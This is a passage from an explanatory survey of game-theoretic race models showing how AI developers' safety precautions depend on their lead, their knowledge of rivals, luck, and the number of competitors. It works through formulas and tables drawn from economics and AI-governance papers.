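This reasoning fails if the follower can *leapfrog*, which means taking the lead. For instance, if research has two stages, a lucky follower may finish the first before the leader does. A follower can also leapfrog if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower can make up ground before the leader reacts.

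Fudenberg and colleagues model the delay by dividing the race into periods. In each period, a firm can stop, advance one unit, or advance two units at more than twice the cost. It sees its rival's choice only after the period ends. The table applies their formulas to a race in which the patent is worth 100, a slow period costs 5, a fast one costs 15, and the leader has three units to go.

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
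|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Fast | Fast | 20 | 20 |
| 1 unit | Fast 57% of the time, otherwise slow | Quits 89% of the time, otherwise fast | 79 | 0 |
| 2 units or more | Slow | Quits | 85 | 0 |

Tied firms together spend 60 on work that one firm could finish for 15. When one firm leads by one unit, both have to be unpredictable. If the leader always went slowly, the laggard would catch up, and if it always hurried, the laggard would quit and the leader would have hurried unnecessarily.

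Doubling the prize makes a leader that is one unit ahead hurry 82 percent of the time instead of 57 percent, but it changes nothing when the gap is two units or more. Halving the delay before firms learn of each other's progress also halves the largest gap at which the laggard still competes, and with no delay, any lead ends the race.

Laggards sometimes win real innovation races. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of Celera Genomics, which started behind the Human Genome Project but completed a draft of the human genome in 2000 and, by his account, beat it. He argues that existing models could not explain this, because the laggard in their multistage races gives way to the leader.

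### How effort changes with the gap

A follower has more reason to continue when progress is uncertain. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added uncertainty about the technology and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap between them shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, similarly found that in a two-stage race the leader does more research and both firms speed up if the follower catches up.

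The patent example above suggests why a leader might try harder than a laggard. A leader one unit ahead expects 79 but would expect only 20 in a tie, so it would lose about 59 if the laggard caught up. The laggard would gain much less by drawing level, going from 0 to 20, because two tied firms waste so much of the prize on hurrying.

These models support the idea that close races are the most intense, but the result depends on the kind of race. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, where a firm's lead is the number of innovations it has made beyond its rival's. Competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to have a chance of leaving its rival behind for a long time. It also invests when behind, to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting out of reach.

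If AI development has no finish line, as Anthropic argues, Hörner's model may describe it better than a patent-race model does. The leader might then rush hardest when it is comfortably ahead and sees a chance to stay there. Measures that lengthen the lead could therefore make the leader rush more, although in Harris and Vickers's model a longer lead would make it slow down.

### Escaping competition

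Firms the same distance apart can also compete more or less fiercely, for example by cutting prices or agreeing not to. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries in which two firms improve their technology one step at a time. The firms are always either level or one step apart, because whenever the leader advances, the laggard copies the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from more research, so only level firms and laggards do any.

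Each step lowers a firm's costs. A leader can set a price that the laggard cannot match, so the laggard earns nothing. Level firms earn more the more they collude. If they collude fully, they share the profit a leader would have earned, and if they don't collude at all, a price war leaves both with nothing.

Let π be the leader's profit and c the strength of competition, from 0.5 for full collusion to 1 for a price war. Let h be the rate at which laggards catch up by copying, without doing any research. Research costs rise with the square of its pace, and firms care as much about later profits as about earlier ones. A level firm then innovates at the rate

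n₀ = √(h² + 2cπ) − h,

and a laggard's research moves it forward at the rate

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

The table applies these formulas to an industry in which each step cuts costs by a quarter and h is 0.25 a year. It gives profits per 100 that customers spend.

| | Full collusion | Some competition | Price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Level firm's profit | 12.5 | 5 | 0 |
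| Laggard's profit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in profit from pulling ahead | 12.5 | 20 | 25 |
| Gain in profit from drawing level | 12.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Level firm's research (steps a year) | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Laggard's research (steps a year) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Share of time the firms are level | 45% | 34% | 29% |
| Total steps a year, including copying | 0.554 | 0.577 | 0.573 |

Competition doubles what a level firm gains by getting ahead, so level firms innovate faster. Aghion and colleagues call this the *escape-competition effect*. Laggards innovate more slowly, because competition removes the profit from catching up. They still do some research in a price war, since a firm that catches up can then take the lead.

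Competition also changes how often firms are level. When firms collude, they have little incentive to break a tie, so ties last a long time and extra competition mostly affects level firms. In a price war, ties end quickly, and most of the time one firm is behind and discouraged from catching up. Total innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, in an inverted U. In this example, the total varies by only about 4 percent, while a level firm's research rate rises by more than 60 percent. With other values of h and π, innovation only rises with competition or only falls.

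Each column shows how the gap between firms affects research spending. In a price war, each level firm spends 12.5% of its sales on research, while a laggard spends about 1%. Under full collusion, the figures are 4.8% and 3.2%. Being level raises research spending in both cases, but by far more when competition is fierce.

In the table, fiercer competition also makes ties rarer, so fierce competition does not always mean a close race. Easier copying makes ties more common. If the copying rate doubles during a price war, the firms are level 44 percent of the time instead of 29 percent, but each level firm's research rate falls from 0.50 to 0.37 because a lead does not last as long.

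### The evidence

Aghion and colleagues tested the inverted U using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by profit margins, on a scale where 1 means that firms sell at cost and lower values mean higher margins.

Innovation peaked at a competition level of about 0.95, which was also the median, so the data covered both sides of the peak well. The fitted curve implies that innovation was about 30 percent below its peak at the highest level of competition in the data (0.99) and about 70 percent below it at the lowest (0.87).

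Innovation can also affect competition, for example when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. To allow for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy, including the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and the decisions of Britain's competition authority. The estimates barely changed. When they replaced patents with research spending, they found the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

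The data fitted two more of the model's predictions. In industries with more competition, the average firm was further behind the most productive one. In industries where firms were closer together, there was more innovation at every level of competition, and the inverted U was steeper.

Not every study finds an inverted U. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, repeated the test on American manufacturing firms, using exchange rates as the outside source of changes in competition, and found a mildly negative relationship. Hashmi explains the difference with a modified model in which British industries are more level than American ones, and the data support this. Differences between the two samples could also explain it. Liebman and Reynolds (2018), in *Competitive Pressure, Innovation, and Trade Protection*, write that other studies have found both positive and negative relationships.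 The overall curve is therefore a weak basis for predictions about a new industry such as AI.

Two laboratory experiments support the effect on level firms more directly. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) had players pay for research that could move their technology up one step. They made competition fiercer by lowering the earnings of level players, as in the table above. Level players then invested significantly more in research, and lagging players invested less. Because the experimenters set the earnings, innovation could not have caused the change in competition, as it might have in the data on firms.

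### From speed to safety

All these models and tests are about how much research firms do and how fast they advance. Fudenberg and Koh point out that research in the older patent-race models does not risk disaster for everyone. Extra speed, like extra effort in a contest, lowers safety only if it takes resources away from safety work. When a rival draws level, a laboratory can keep its whole safety team if it speeds up by hiring more engineers rather than by moving people over from safety.

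Hiring more testers doesn't help a laboratory that is short of time. If it used to release a system once a year and now releases one every two months, it can't finish a three-month test on each system before the next is due.

The same reasoning applies when a follower quits. In the model with delayed information, the leader then slows to the cheaper pace, which leaves it with more time and money. It could spend them on safety, but a patent race gives it no reason to.

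## What rivals know about each other, and how much luck decides

The formula s = Δ/e assumes that the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is and that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Real developers know less about each other, and luck affects who finishes first. Without these two assumptions, a narrow lead can matter much less, and in very uncertain races a tie can even be the safest position.

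### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solve their model separately for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In each case, a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. This *capability range*, µ, is the largest possible gap between two teams divided by what a team would gain by skipping all its precautions. If full precautions take three months, the strongest possible team is three months ahead of the weakest possible one at µ = 1, and six months ahead at µ = 2. The rules below are for two teams.

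When nobody knows anything, both teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each has an even chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so this extra chance is worth es × ε/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

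s = µ/(2e), or 1 if µ/(2e) is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to a state in which teams don't know their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it.

When each team knows only its own capability, x, the rule is

s = x/(1 + e), or 1 if x/(1 + e) is greater than 1.

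Stronger teams are again more careful, because they expect to win and so have more to fear from their own carelessness. They give up part of their advantage for safety, which brings the scores closer together. At maximum enmity the scores are only half as spread out as the capabilities, so a small cut in safety is twice as likely to change the winner as it was when nobody knew anything. When µ is no greater than 2, the strongest possible team is exactly as careful as every team was when nobody knew anything, and all weaker teams are less careful.

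When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, as before. The table gives the disaster risk for two teams at maximum enmity.

| Capability range (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 10 | 0 | 1/75 (1.3%) | 29/300 (9.7%) |

### Weak winners and close pairs

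Again at maximum enmity, a leader with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it knows only its own capability. If it then learns that its rival's capability is 0.1, it can raise its safety to 0.9, but if the rival's is 0.9, it has to cut its safety to 0.1. Revealing capabilities therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous.

At µ = 1 these two effects cancel out. The leader's rival is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the leader's own capability, x, so the gap averages x/2, which is also the safety level the leader would choose without seeing its rival. At µ = 2, the gap is larger than 1 in a quarter of races. The leader is already fully safe at a gap of 1, so a larger gap adds no safety, while leaders with close rivals still cut their precautions as much as before. The risk is therefore 5/12 when everyone knows all the capabilities and only 1/3 when each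 team knows only its own.

The difference is much larger at µ = 10. With hidden capabilities, only teams below 2 cut any precautions, and such a team wins only if its rival is weaker still. The winner has therefore cut precautions only when both teams are below 2, which happens in 4 percent of races. With known capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the gap is less than 1, however strong both teams are, and this happens in 19 percent of races. The difference grows as the range of capabilities widens because weak winners become rare much faster than close pairs do.

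Low enmity can reverse this ranking. At µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.1, disaster risk is about 39 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 10 percent when everyone knows all of them. A leader that can see the gap needs a lead of only 0.1 to be fully safe. A weak team that can't see its rival hardly minds losing, but it has less reason to ease off in the race because it could only beat weaker teams. Those teams are even less careful, so letting them win would be no safer.

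For capability ranges of at least 1 + e, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas make known capabilities riskier than hidden ones when

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e).

At an enmity of 0.5, for example, the ranking changes at a range of about 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (1 + e) cubed instead of squared. This must be a mistake, because at maximum enmity the cube would put the change at µ = 3, but the table shows known capabilities are already riskier at µ = 2.

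### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*) keep the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues' older model but determine the winner using a contest success function with decisiveness m. Every race is a coin toss when m = 0, and the results approach those of the older model as m grows without limit.

Suppose two teams know that they are level. An extra 0.01 of performance then raises a team's chance of winning by m/4 percentage points. Weighing this gain against the added risk of disaster, as before, gives a safety level of

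s = 2/(me), or 1 if 2/(me) is greater than 1.

At an enmity of 0.9, tied teams take full precautions as long as m is below about 2.2. Performance still counts for a lot at that level, where a team that dropped all its precautions while its rival kept them would win about 90 percent of the time. But it would then be certain to cause a disaster. Smaller cuts aren't worthwhile either, because they increase the risk of disaster more than the chance of winning.

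The next table shows the model's probability of disaster for other gaps, when both teams know the gap and enmity is 0.9.

| Capability gap (Δ) | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 53% | 73% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% | 0% |

Without luck, closing the gap from 0.2 to 0 raises the risk by 22 percentage points. At m = 5 the same change adds only about 3 points, though a gap of 1 is still far safer than a tie. At m = 2 a tie is the safest position in the table, because both tied teams take full precautions. A team that is behind wins less often, so it has less to lose by skipping some precautions.

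More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, but luck raises the risk at some wide gaps. At a gap of 0.5, the risk rises from 44 percent with no luck to 53 percent with m = 10, because a careless laggard then wins about a fifth of the time.

In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that even moderate uncertainty about the path of development keeps close rivals from racing to the bottom. As evidence, they note that leading AI laboratories publish their capabilities and still invest in safety. The table supports this only in part. At m = 5, luck matters a good deal, since a team ahead by 0.2 in performance still loses more than a quarter of the time. Yet tied teams run a 56 percent risk of disaster. The same tied teams would take full precautions if their enmity were 0.4 instead of 0.9. So the laboratories' investment in safety could reflect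 low enmity just as well as uncertainty.

### Should rivals see each other's capabilities?

When the model includes luck, the safest state of knowledge depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot disaster risk for a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Below a decisiveness of about 6, the race is safer if the teams know each other's capabilities, and above 6 it is safer if each knows only its own. At a decisiveness of 6, a team ahead by 0.1 in performance wins about 65 percent of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins about 95 percent.

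Emery and colleagues give figures on either side of this point in their earlier draft. At m = 4, the figures imply a disaster risk of 36 percent when capabilities are hidden and 31 percent when they are known. At m = 7, the risks are 45 and 47 percent. These differences are small compared with the effect of decisiveness, since raising m from 4 to 7 adds 9 points to the risk when capabilities are hidden and 16 when they are known.

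The value of 6 is also specific to this case. At this range and enmity, when luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give almost exactly the same risk, 49.5 percent, whether capabilities are hidden or known. A different range or level of enmity would move the point where the ranking changes, or remove it.

As decisiveness (m) falls, races in which teams know each other's capabilities become safer than races in which they don't, because teams that know they are close respond most strongly to the change. When m drops from 10 to 5, an extra 0.01 of performance raises a tied team's chance of winning by 1.25 percentage points instead of 2.5. This halves the temptation to cut precautions, so the team's safety level doubles from 0.22 to 0.44.

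A team that doesn't know its rival's capability has to average over all the rivals it might face. More luck makes a small edge less useful against a close rival but more useful against a distant one, because the result against a distant rival was previously almost certain. When neither team knows either capability, the same fall in m reduces the average gain from a small edge from 0.63 to 0.56 percentage points. A team that knows only its own capability is in a similar position, so its safety also recovers more slowly. The extra luck also lets weak, careless teams beat strong ones more often.

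Complete ignorance remains the safest of the three states in the plotted case. Disaster risk under ignorance is about 20 percent without luck, 11 percent at m = 10 and 1 percent at m = 5. But ignorance isn't much use as a policy. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on what racers know, since a state or company will normally have some idea of how to build its own technology. A government can influence whether developers publish test results, but it can't easily stop them from learning about themselves.

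In most real cases, developers probably know some but not all of their rivals' capabilities. A developer can test a rival's public model but not the one the rival is still using only internally, so it learns about the rival's progress late. Fudenberg and Koh include this kind of delay in their model. A leader might then overestimate its lead and take more precautions than its actual lead allows, or cut safety because it wrongly believes a rival is close.

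### When the loser's precautions matter too

Luck offers less protection if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, for example because every competitor runs dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to such races by giving the winner's safety level a weight of γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ.

A winning team's precautions then provide only part of the protection. A losing team's provide some too, but protecting the rival's success is worth only 1 − e as much to it. For tied teams that know they are tied, the safety level becomes

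s = 2(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)) / (me), or 1 if this is greater than 1.

Luck gives much less reassurance about close races if both teams' safety counts equally, rather than only the winner's. At m = 2 and an enmity of 0.9, the tied teams took full precautions when only the winner's safety counted. If both count equally, each team chooses a safety level of about 0.61, and disaster risk rises from 0 to 39 percent. At m = 5, the risk rises from 56 to 76 percent.

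When teams know nothing, this version is also much riskier. In the plotted case with m = 5, the risk rises from about 1 percent to about 45 percent.

However, at lower levels of enmity, a weak team with hidden capabilities may become more careful, because its choices now affect the outcome even if it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this does not make up for the weaker incentives to be careful among the teams more likely to win. They suggest focusing less on weak developers and more on capable ones, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

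### How decisive are AI races?

Decisiveness depends partly on how researchers make progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a more decisive race if developers can reach advanced AI by training known kinds of systems with more computing power, especially if powerful abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. The developer with the most chips would then have a fairly predictable advantage. If progress depends on finding new algorithms, a smaller team could find the right one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect decisiveness to rise during a race as the technology matures and the remaining steps become clearer.

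Developers who think a little more speed will decide who wins the race will cut precautions, even if the outcome will depend mostly on luck. Exaggerated claims that the path to advanced AI is now certain could therefore make a race more dangerous. A developer that doesn't believe such claims might still cut precautions because it thinks its rival believes them.

No one has measured m for AI. Gan uses a similar parameter for how strongly earlier arrival improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research, then sets the parameter to the value that makes this their best choice. With that value, a laboratory that arrives a year before its only rival wins the prize about 71 percent of the time. This is a fairly indecisive contest, but the figure depends on the assumed research share and on other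 assumptions about risk and the prize.

Gan's parameter also describes a different contest from the one Emery and colleagues have in mind. Research could be decisive even if the market is not. For example, computing power might reliably determine which laboratory builds the best system, while customers stay with the product they already use. The market may matter more to companies that care mainly about sales, while governments seeking a military advantage may care more about who builds the system first.

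The uncertainty about m also matters in Roussel and colleagues' model. With decisiveness at 10, a state level with a racing rival pauses only if a disaster seems at least about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. Halving decisiveness to 5 lowers that threshold to about 2.2. Roussel and colleagues attribute this change to uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, and decisiveness controls only how much luck affects which one. Modeling the possibility that neither succeeds would require a separate outcome.

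The claim that close races reduce safety is strongest when rivals know they are close and a small lead decides who wins. Rivals that can't see the gap can't respond to it, although a developer that believes it is weak may still be careless. If they can see the gap but luck matters a lot, being level gives them less reason to cut precautions. Publishing capability scores could make an uncertain race safer by letting developers with a long lead relax, but it could also make a predictable race between close rivals more dangerous.

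## More rivals compared with closer rivals

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when rivals know each other's capabilities, extra teams add danger only because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. Other models keep all developers evenly matched and vary only their number, and their results differ on whether a more crowded race is more dangerous.

### How extra teams narrow the gap

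With n teams and a capability range of µ, the gap between the best two averages µ/(n + 1). If every team knows all the capabilities and µ is no greater than e, the average disaster risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)),

which is 1 minus the average gap divided by enmity. When µ and e are both 1, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap from 0.33 to 0.17 and raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent. The smaller gap accounts for the whole increase.

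A newcomer can also make a particular race safer. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 and enmity is at its maximum, so the leader's safety level is only 0.1. A newcomer below 0.4 changes nothing, one between 0.4 and 0.6 narrows the gap between the top two teams, and one above 0.6 widens it. A newcomer at 0.9, for example, leads by 0.4 and has a safety level of 0.4. If the newcomer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it is twice as likely to make this race safer as to make it more dangerous. If the first two teams are at 0.6 and 0.9 instead, a newcomer can only narrow the gap or leave it unchanged.

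When teams can't see the gap, their number affects safety in other ways. The table applies the model's formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

If no team has any information, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Dropping a precaution raises that chance by the same amount however many rivals there are. But a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, so the expected harm from dropping a precaution shrinks as n grows. Teams therefore choose a safety level of µ/(en), which falls as the number of rivals grows.

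If teams know only their own capabilities, more rivals can reduce the risk. At µ = 5, a team with one rival takes full precautions once its capability reaches 1.5, while a team with four rivals does so only at 3. Weak teams are more careless in the larger race, but they seldom win it. All five teams are below 3 in only 8 percent of races, and even then the strongest is usually close to 3 and almost fully safe.

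Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless think that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to make sure the divided teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

### Many equal contestants

Contest theory can isolate the effect of the number of contestants by assuming they are all equal. When N equal contestants compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 1, each spends (N − 1)/N². Their total spending is (N − 1)/N, a special case of a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026). Going from two contestants to five lowers each one's spending from 0.25 to 0.16 but raises the total from 0.5 to 0.8.

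Total effort depends on when contestants choose their efforts, as well as on how many contestants there are. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), four contestants who choose simultaneously exert a total effort of 0.75, while three who choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, exert about 0.79.

Innovation races can follow the same pattern. In the model of Loury (1979), firms commit all their research spending at the start. Each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but the first innovation still arrives earlier. Lee and Wilde (1980) showed that each firm spends more as rivals are added if firms pay for research continuously until one of them succeeds.

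More rivals can therefore make each developer hurry less while making the industry as a whole faster. The effect on safety depends partly on whether the danger comes from the most careless developer, the winner, or all developers combined.

### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In Polborn's model, N developers each decide how loosely to restrict their own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make a version stronger, but if any developer passes a danger point, everyone suffers a disaster. The danger point is the same for every version, and nobody knows in advance where it is. If nobody passes it, the developers compete for a prize, and a developer with looseness x wins with a probability proportional to xᵐ, where m measures how decisive the contest is. Polborn compares this to criminal gangs, which gain from using more violence than their rivals until the government cracks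 down on all of them.

A developer gains nothing by being stricter than the loosest one, because that weakens its product without lowering the risk. All the developers therefore end up with the same restrictions. The developer that most wants to win determines how strict these restrictions can be, because if it isn't tempted to loosen them, no other developer will be. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, but Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, which developers might naturally coordinate on.

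The ratio π is the gain from winning divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured against surviving but losing the race. At π = 0.1, a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09.

If a developer loosens its restrictions by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by about m(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Weighing this against the harm from a disaster gives the pressure to loosen restrictions:

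m(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)).

The table shows this pressure at m = 1.

| Developers | π = 0.1 | π = 1 | π = 3 | π = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.321 | 0.536 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.133 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.450 |

Two is the most dangerous number of competing developers only when π is below 1. At π = 1, two and three are equally dangerous. The most dangerous number is three when π is between 1 and 5, and four when π is between 5 and 11.

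Extra rivals reduce the pressure to cut corners because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat all of them. But they also increase it, because each developer has a smaller chance of the prize and so less to lose in a disaster. This second effect hardly matters if the prize is small compared with survival. If the prize is nearly all a developer cares about, the pressure approaches m(N − 1)/N and always rises with the number of rivals.

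Polborn considers it a mild assumption that π is below 1, because a developer with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning and disaster. The assumption is reasonable if disaster means human extinction. But Polborn also applies the model to lesser harms, such as the social disruption AI might cause by quickly replacing most traditional jobs. A company could easily value winning more than avoiding its own share of that harm.

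Polborn gives an example in which disaster risk rises in proportion to looseness, with π = 0.1 and m as high as 30. A single developer would take no risk. With two, the disaster risk is 42 percent, and with five the formula gives 32 percent. However, the formula only tests whether a tiny loosening would benefit a developer. At 32 percent, loosening its restrictions by 5 percent would raise one developer's chance of winning from 20 to 52 percent and add less than 2 percentage points to the disaster risk. The developer would gain from doing this, so 32 percent is not an equilibrium. Under Polborn's full condition, which also covers large changes, the safest equilibrium for five developers has a disaster risk of about 38 percent. Two is still the worst number of developers in this example, but extra rivals reduce the risk much less than the formula suggests.

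### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Polborn also worked with Bueno de Mesquita and a third economist on a later model in which fragmentation increases risk. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose N equal firms share 100 units of resources. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed, and its chance of avoiding a disaster is proportional to its spending on safety. Only the first AGI can cause a disaster. In equilibrium, each firm spends e(N − 1)/N units on speed for every unit it spends on safety, where e is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, two firms together spend 20 units on speed and have 40 each left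 for safety. Five firms together spend about 29 units on speed and have about 14 each left for safety.

Part of the harm comes from dividing the safety work. Even if the five firms spent no more on speed than the two did, each would have only 16 units for safety. If they shared everything they learned about safety, dividing the work would do less harm.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. A firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI below that size and to lose above it, but firms keep racing even when they expect to lose. Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains why in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A disaster would hurt a firm even if it had left the race, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win.

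For example, suppose that whoever reaches AGI first has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth −1 to everyone, and a firm that loses safely gets 0. Being first is worth −0.2, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, letting the rival win is worth −0.6, so racing is better by 0.4. Racing would still be better by 0.4 if a disaster were worth −100. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI. The loss from a disaster appears in every player's payoff, so its size doesn't deter anyone from racing. This reasoning fails if a firm's decision to race makes a disaster more likely.

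Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also changes at the critical size. In markets with few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also developing faster. Above the critical size, they make a disaster more likely. Limiting each firm's computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous, even if it would help in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for the remaining firms.

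### Why the models disagree

Polborn's model and the later one differ most in who can cause a disaster. In Polborn's model, a developer that makes its restrictions looser than everyone else's endangers the world even if its product loses. The added risk is the same with nine rivals as with one, but the developer gains less from loosening when it has more rivals. In the later model, only the first AGI is dangerous, so a firm's carelessness matters only if it wins. With nine equal rivals, a firm has a 10 percent chance of winning, so it has less reason to take precautions.

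The two models also treat resources differently. Polborn's developers don't draw on a common pool, so a newcomer doesn't make it harder for the others to be careful. The only drawback of restraint for them is a weaker product, whereas safety in the later model uses up resources that could increase speed. The 2025 result is therefore more relevant to an entrant with its own funding, and the 2026 result to the break-up of an existing company.

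Polborn's optimistic result also depends on assuming a single danger point. Under that assumption, if four systems with the same restrictions are safe, a fifth is certain to be safe as well. If each system instead had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk would be 19 percent with two systems and 41 percent with five, even if no developer became less careful.

In one version of Gan's model, every laboratory adds a fixed source of danger. Apart from constants, the incentive to win the contest follows the same formula as Polborn's pressure, with π replaced by the ratio of the prize's value to what a surviving laboratory keeps without it. This ratio is 3 in Gan's scenario, so the incentive is strongest with three laboratories, as in the π = 3 column above. With more than three, each laboratory may slow down, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations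 for up to five laboratories because each additional one adds a source of danger.

The main version of Gan's model divides a fixed amount of danger among the laboratories, so adding a laboratory increases the total only if behaviour changes. With more laboratories, each one's research accounts for a smaller share of the danger, so each has less reason to slow down. The risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The laboratories are equally advanced and each keeps its own computing power, so neither a smaller gap nor divided resources can explain the increase.

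The number of rivals can also change how they respond when one of them slows down. In Gan's scenario, if one of two laboratories slows slightly, the other slows too, but if one of four does so, the others speed up. A little extra speed makes more difference when a laboratory's chance of winning is close to even. With three equal rivals, that chance is 25 percent, and it moves closer to even when one rival falls back. With one equal rival, the chance starts at even and moves away from it when the rival slows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic and expect competitors to respond to a convincing commitment to slow down by slowing down as well.

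More similar technologies don't necessarily make competition safer. In Polborn's model, extra systems add no risk because there is a single danger point. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms choose to deploy AI. Firms seeking a first-mover advantage may deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. Firms may also wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments, in which case competition delays deployment.

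None of these models establishes how people or companies respond to extra rivals, and there is little direct evidence. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a simplified development race in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between language models. But the game penalises only the winner for unsafe development, so it omits the shared disaster that makes the economic models disagree. In most of those economic models, including Polborn's and Gan's, developers also start in equal positions, although Stafford and colleagues' has a three-player version with unequal positions.

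## When a trailing rival is more dangerous than an equal one

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laggard never wins, so it does harm only by making the leader hurry. Stafford and colleagues model a race in which the laggard can keep deploying risky systems of its own until somebody wins. In such a race, a disaster can become much less likely when the laggard catches up.

### How the race works

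Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, which would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a probability α of moving up one level.

In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology. It can deploy any version up to its own knowledge level, and a higher version gives it a better chance of winning. A "version" covers both how a state designs the technology and how it uses it. For example, President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This improved the chances of stopping an invasion, but Eisenhower knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

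A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or do nothing, in which case the race continues. The risk of disaster depends on how well the state understands what it is deploying. In *full deployment*, a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, and the risk is δ₀. A state at level 2 can instead choose *partial deployment*, deploying a level-1 version at a lower risk, δ₁. At level 3 the technology is completely safe and certain to work, so the first state to reach that level wins.

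A level-1 version does nothing with probability σ₁. Otherwise it ends the race, by winning or by causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call the probability that it ends the race, 1 − σ₁, *low-tech performance*. If the disaster risks stay fixed, higher low-tech performance means a better chance of winning.

The next table shows the odds in one of their numerical examples, with low-tech performance set at 0.14.

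| Deployment | Wins | Causes a disaster | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 state, level-1 version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Level-2 state, level-1 version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
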